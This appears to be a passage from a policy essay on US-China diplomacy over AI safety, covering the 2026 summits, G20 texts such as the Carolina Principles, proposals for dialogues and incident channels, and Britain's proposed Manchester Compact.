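Scientists can discuss terms that officials can't yet mention. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, who attend as individuals. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese Turing Award winner, agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. When Amodei proposed a speed limit on self-improving AI two and a half years later, neither the US nor China had turned that red line into a rule.

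The record on military AI is more encouraging. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been holding unofficial talks on the subject since 2019 when the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can show that the talks caused the agreement, but they gave both sides time to work out what such a promise might cover.

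People who join these dialogues are usually more worried about AI than their governments are. Andrew Yao's support for a draft, for example, is weak evidence that China's Ministry of State Security would accept it. The dialogues are therefore better for testing wording and finding technical errors than for predicting whether governments will agree.

### The UN, the G20 or a small group

China prefers the United Nations, where the United States has refused to accept central control of AI. The UN held a Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in the consultations, governments ranked help for poorer countries first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The General Assembly has authorised only one more meeting.

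Each power has also set up its own international group. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, have signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 have signed the declaration of the American-led Pax Silica. Some participants in a July Brookings dialogue feared that the two groups would deepen the division. A proposer who needs both governments' consent should avoid launching a plan in either group.

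The G20, a group of large economies, includes both the United States and China. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their statements about AI. He sees this as proof that cooperation can survive rivalry elsewhere, but it may only show that G20 drafters leave disputes out. Members also don't always attend. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and declined to endorse its declaration, partly because of concerns about the host, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

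As G20 host in 2026, the United States asked the other members not to create any new institution for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*. Ministers from every member, including China and Russia, then endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text. It recommends separate rules for each industry and advises governments not to set up new AI regulators, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. G20 leaders are due to adopt it at their summit in Florida in December.

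The Carolina Principles show how a weak agreement can get in the way of a stronger one, because a stronger one might need the kind of body that members have just agreed to avoid. The risk depends on how much the weak agreement lowers the chance of the strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong agreement is worth 100 and a weak one 10. A proposer who asks for the strong one at once has a 20 per cent chance of getting it, so that attempt is worth 20. The weak one has a 90 per cent chance, and if the parties sign it, they later replace it with the strong one with probability *q*. Starting with the weak one is worth

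0.9 × (100 × *q* + 10 × (1 − *q*)) = 9 + 81*q*,

which is more than 20 if *q* is above about 13.6 per cent. Starting small is therefore the better choice unless it cuts the chance of the strong agreement by about a third or more.

Some weak agreements make a stronger one more likely. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research and sharing information about the ozone layer, but two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. A channel for reporting AI accidents could help in the same way by giving both governments more evidence of danger. Before accepting a weak text, a drafter should check whether it forbids or delays anything the stronger one would need.

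### Sanctions and accusations

Governments often make safety proposals in the same weeks that they accuse or punish each other. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the American advisory on distillation and repeated some of its complaints. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Hostile acts have not affected talks consistently. In the week when China endorsed the Carolina Principles, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety to control AI. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rules. But China suspended the arms-control consultations it had begun with the United States in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. In these few cases, hostile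 acts stopped officials from discussing weapons in detail, though leaders still approved texts that required little of them.

Keeping accusations out of a proposal, and not publishing it in the same week as an accusation, is more practical than waiting for a calm month. The wait may last years, and the danger may grow in the meantime. Separating the proposal from accusations might have softened the Chinese reaction to Amodei, although the chip clauses would have caused trouble in any month.

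### Three modest routes

Three recent plans for US-China talks avoid asking either country to slow down. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. They would compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, and might share a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. American officials could also learn from China's compulsory registration and testing. The talks would not require trust. In conversation, officials who have thought hard about a danger tend to show that they have, which is some evidence of what they will do.

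Sheehan opposes giving China chips in exchange for safety work. If that trade is all Chinese officials want, he would walk away, because he thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail. His reasoning is convincing for research, which takes sustained effort, but less so for simpler duties such as reporting accidents, which a government can carry out even if it only wants the chips. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough.

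War on the Rocks uses Cold War examples to discuss confidence-building measures. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, and they are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement.

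The American experience with China is less reassuring than the Soviet examples. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have also objected that crisis channels encourage American forces to take risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

The third plan comes from Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism and drafted the plan with Astra, an OpenAI model. His Strategic AI Dialogue would meet every three months in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with Bessent and He Lifeng in charge. Both would attend at least two meetings a year so that decisions were not left to officials without authority. Chinese military and security officials would take part, since civilian regulators can't discuss some of the worst dangers. Companies would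 advise governments but not negotiate for them. Bishop doubts the politics will allow it. His plan also lists more than 30 agencies and an agenda that ranges from nuclear weapons to unemployment, which could leave little time for any one danger.

| Route | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national measures | Sharing tests helps a rival catch up | It offers no relief from chip controls | Each country adopts a test that the other devised |
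| Confidence-building measures | Warnings reveal weaknesses in American systems | They make American risk-taking safer | Someone answers a warning within hours and sends technical details |
| Strategic AI Dialogue | Beijing may link AI to trade | Washington may set the agenda | Working groups settle something between meetings |

The plans are compatible because Sheehan's mostly covers what officials should discuss and Bishop's covers who should attend. The officials could start by setting up an incident channel. Nuclear weapons are a sensible early topic for all three. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expects more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in either field alone. It also points out that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years even though AI changes every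 few months.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September and November 2026

At the end of Xi's state visit in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI, with another round in November. The White House fact sheet called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, kept "artificial intelligence" and did not mention a new name.

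A difference in substance matters more. According to War on the Rocks, the Chinese government also said in its account that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. The American passage on the dialogue mentioned only exchanging views on risks and benefits. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while America led by a year or more, CBS News reported. That stance would make it hard for American officials to share the safety tests that Sheehan has in mind.

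The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major" operations. An air-defence system that fired at a missile by itself would break the broad promise but perhaps not the narrow one. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That describes a request by Xi about all AI rather than a joint commitment on weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the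 understanding would work or how anyone would check it.

Both governments had rejected pacing less than two weeks before the September announcement, but they could make it without changing their minds. The dialogue and the channel do not restrict anyone's research or reduce the American lead. Trump could oppose a slowdown and still want a warning if a Chinese AI agent attacked an American hospital. The announcement is therefore almost no evidence that either government has moved closer to accepting a slowdown. The pacing essay may not have helped produce the dialogue, since the leaders had agreed in May to talk.

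### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to broker a broader agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Burnham, the prime minister, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global one, presenting the country as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. Its four parts are human control of AI, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit. He hopes leaders will agree to it in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (International Business Times UK).

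Britain has already brought the two rivals together, at its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It invited China over the objections of former prime minister Liz Truss, and both China and the United States signed the summit's declaration (South China Morning Post, *AI deal shows China, US can cooperate on tech rules despite rivalry*). The declaration stated shared concerns but imposed no duties, so it is a precedent for the compact's principles but not for its independent checks.

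The clearest American response came in September, before the compact had a name. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His administration also told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to US systems. This weakened Britain's main asset, the technical expertise of its AI Security Institute. British officials worried that signing formal agreements then would alienate the White House, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). That week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration on frontier AI safety, which Britain did not join.

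China has questioned whether Britain is a suitable messenger. In early November Britain's cyber security agency warned that China was "highly likely" to be using AI for frequent hacking by 2028. A Chinese foreign-ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied on 4 November that such claims would damage British credibility on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Mao also said that new rules on AI and cyber security should come from the UN. China doesn't always insist on the UN, since it had signed the Bletchley declaration and endorsed the Carolina Principles. The credibility complaint is harder to answer, because Britain can't stop warning its own companies about hackers. But it could show Chinese officials its evidence before publishing, and avoid referring to particular countries in the compact's text.

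Burnham also went public before deciding what he wanted. His team worked on the four principles over the weekend before he announced them to a parliamentary committee, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico analysis. An MP from his own party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. The private soundings are to begin at the Florida summit in December. Some British officials then foresee technical standards that AI companies would largely police themselves, followed by a formal agreement that the United States, China or both would probably resist.

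Both sides could accept parts of the compact. Xi has repeatedly called for human control, and Bessent has endorsed it for military decisions. The White House Accord already encourages voluntary outside audits, so British drafters could borrow its wording for the independent checks. They would also have to show that the checks need no new regulator, or American officials could cite the Carolina Principles to oppose them. The two sides look far less likely to accept compulsory inspection.

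The timetable is also a weakness, since Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait for the November 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He could start earlier with willing countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate on AI. These countries could share tests and incident reports, but they could not slow model development at American and Chinese companies.

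### What to do after a rejection

A proposer whose plan has failed can revise it, find another messenger, wait, or go ahead without the party that refused.

| Response | Signs that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the terms | The refuser names a clause, or repeats the same objection in private | The change loses another veto holder |
| Change the messenger | Readers accept the same text without the author's name, or officials adopt part of it under their own | The new messenger changes or drops the important terms |
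| Wait | The refuser doubts the danger and new evidence is likely, or its government may soon change | The danger arrives first |
| Proceed without the refuser | The regime still works without it, and joining later will be attractive | The refuser sees a hostile bloc, or gains from others' restraint |

The White House adopted outside evaluators under its own label, which is a good example of changing who proposes a measure. The risk is that the new proposer leaves out part of the plan, as the White House's accord left out the coordinated slowdown.

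Waiting works best if the proposer uses the time. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) argued before the September summit that the two governments should build the channels they will need when the dangers become harder to ignore. Events can change minds quickly. A source told Politico that November's cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry convinced Burnham that matters were getting serious. But a proposer who counts on an accident to persuade a rival can't control how bad it will be.

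The Montreal Protocol's first members used most of the chemicals it controlled, so they could go ahead without India and China. The 22 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration can also agree on principles among themselves, but a pacing agreement without the United States or China would leave out many of the developers it was meant to slow.

### A changed position or a smaller request

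When a government says yes after years of saying no, the proposer needs to know whether the government changed its position or the proposer did. In his first term, for example, Trump tried to bring China into three-way talks with Russia on limiting nuclear weapons. China refused, and still does, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller and that the other two should cut theirs first. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nobody should ever start one. They also promised to discuss ways to make such a war less likely.

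China had still not accepted what it had refused before. Trump had wanted talks on denuclearisation, but the declaration contained no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used its sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and China had already signed a statement containing it in January 2022 with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. The new element was a promise by all three leaders to talk about risk, a much smaller request than a limit on warheads.

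A small agreement may still lead to a larger one. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 statement with helping to prepare the 1987 and 1991 treaties that cut American and Soviet missiles. But when governments repeated the statement in 2022, it led to no new limits, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. The results probably differed because the governments wanted different things in each period.

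China's response to the next requests could show whether its position is changing. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches. China has rejected calls for new agreements like this, but it has one with Russia and voluntarily warned the United States before its Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026. Signing would be a modest change because it would make an existing practice binding. Xi also called in Shenzhen for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, so China might also agree to set up a centre for exchanging warnings. Accepting a numerical limit, or dropping its demand that the others cut first, would be much stronger evidence of change.

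The same test applies to AI. To find out whether China's position on pacing has changed, a proposer would have to offer it the clause it refused, with the same chip restrictions attached. If Chinese officials accept only after the restrictions are removed, the proposer has found better terms but has not changed their minds about the old ones. The equivalent for Washington would be a limit on how fast American companies improve their models. Even a successful incident channel would not test either position, because it does not require either government to accept a limit on pace.
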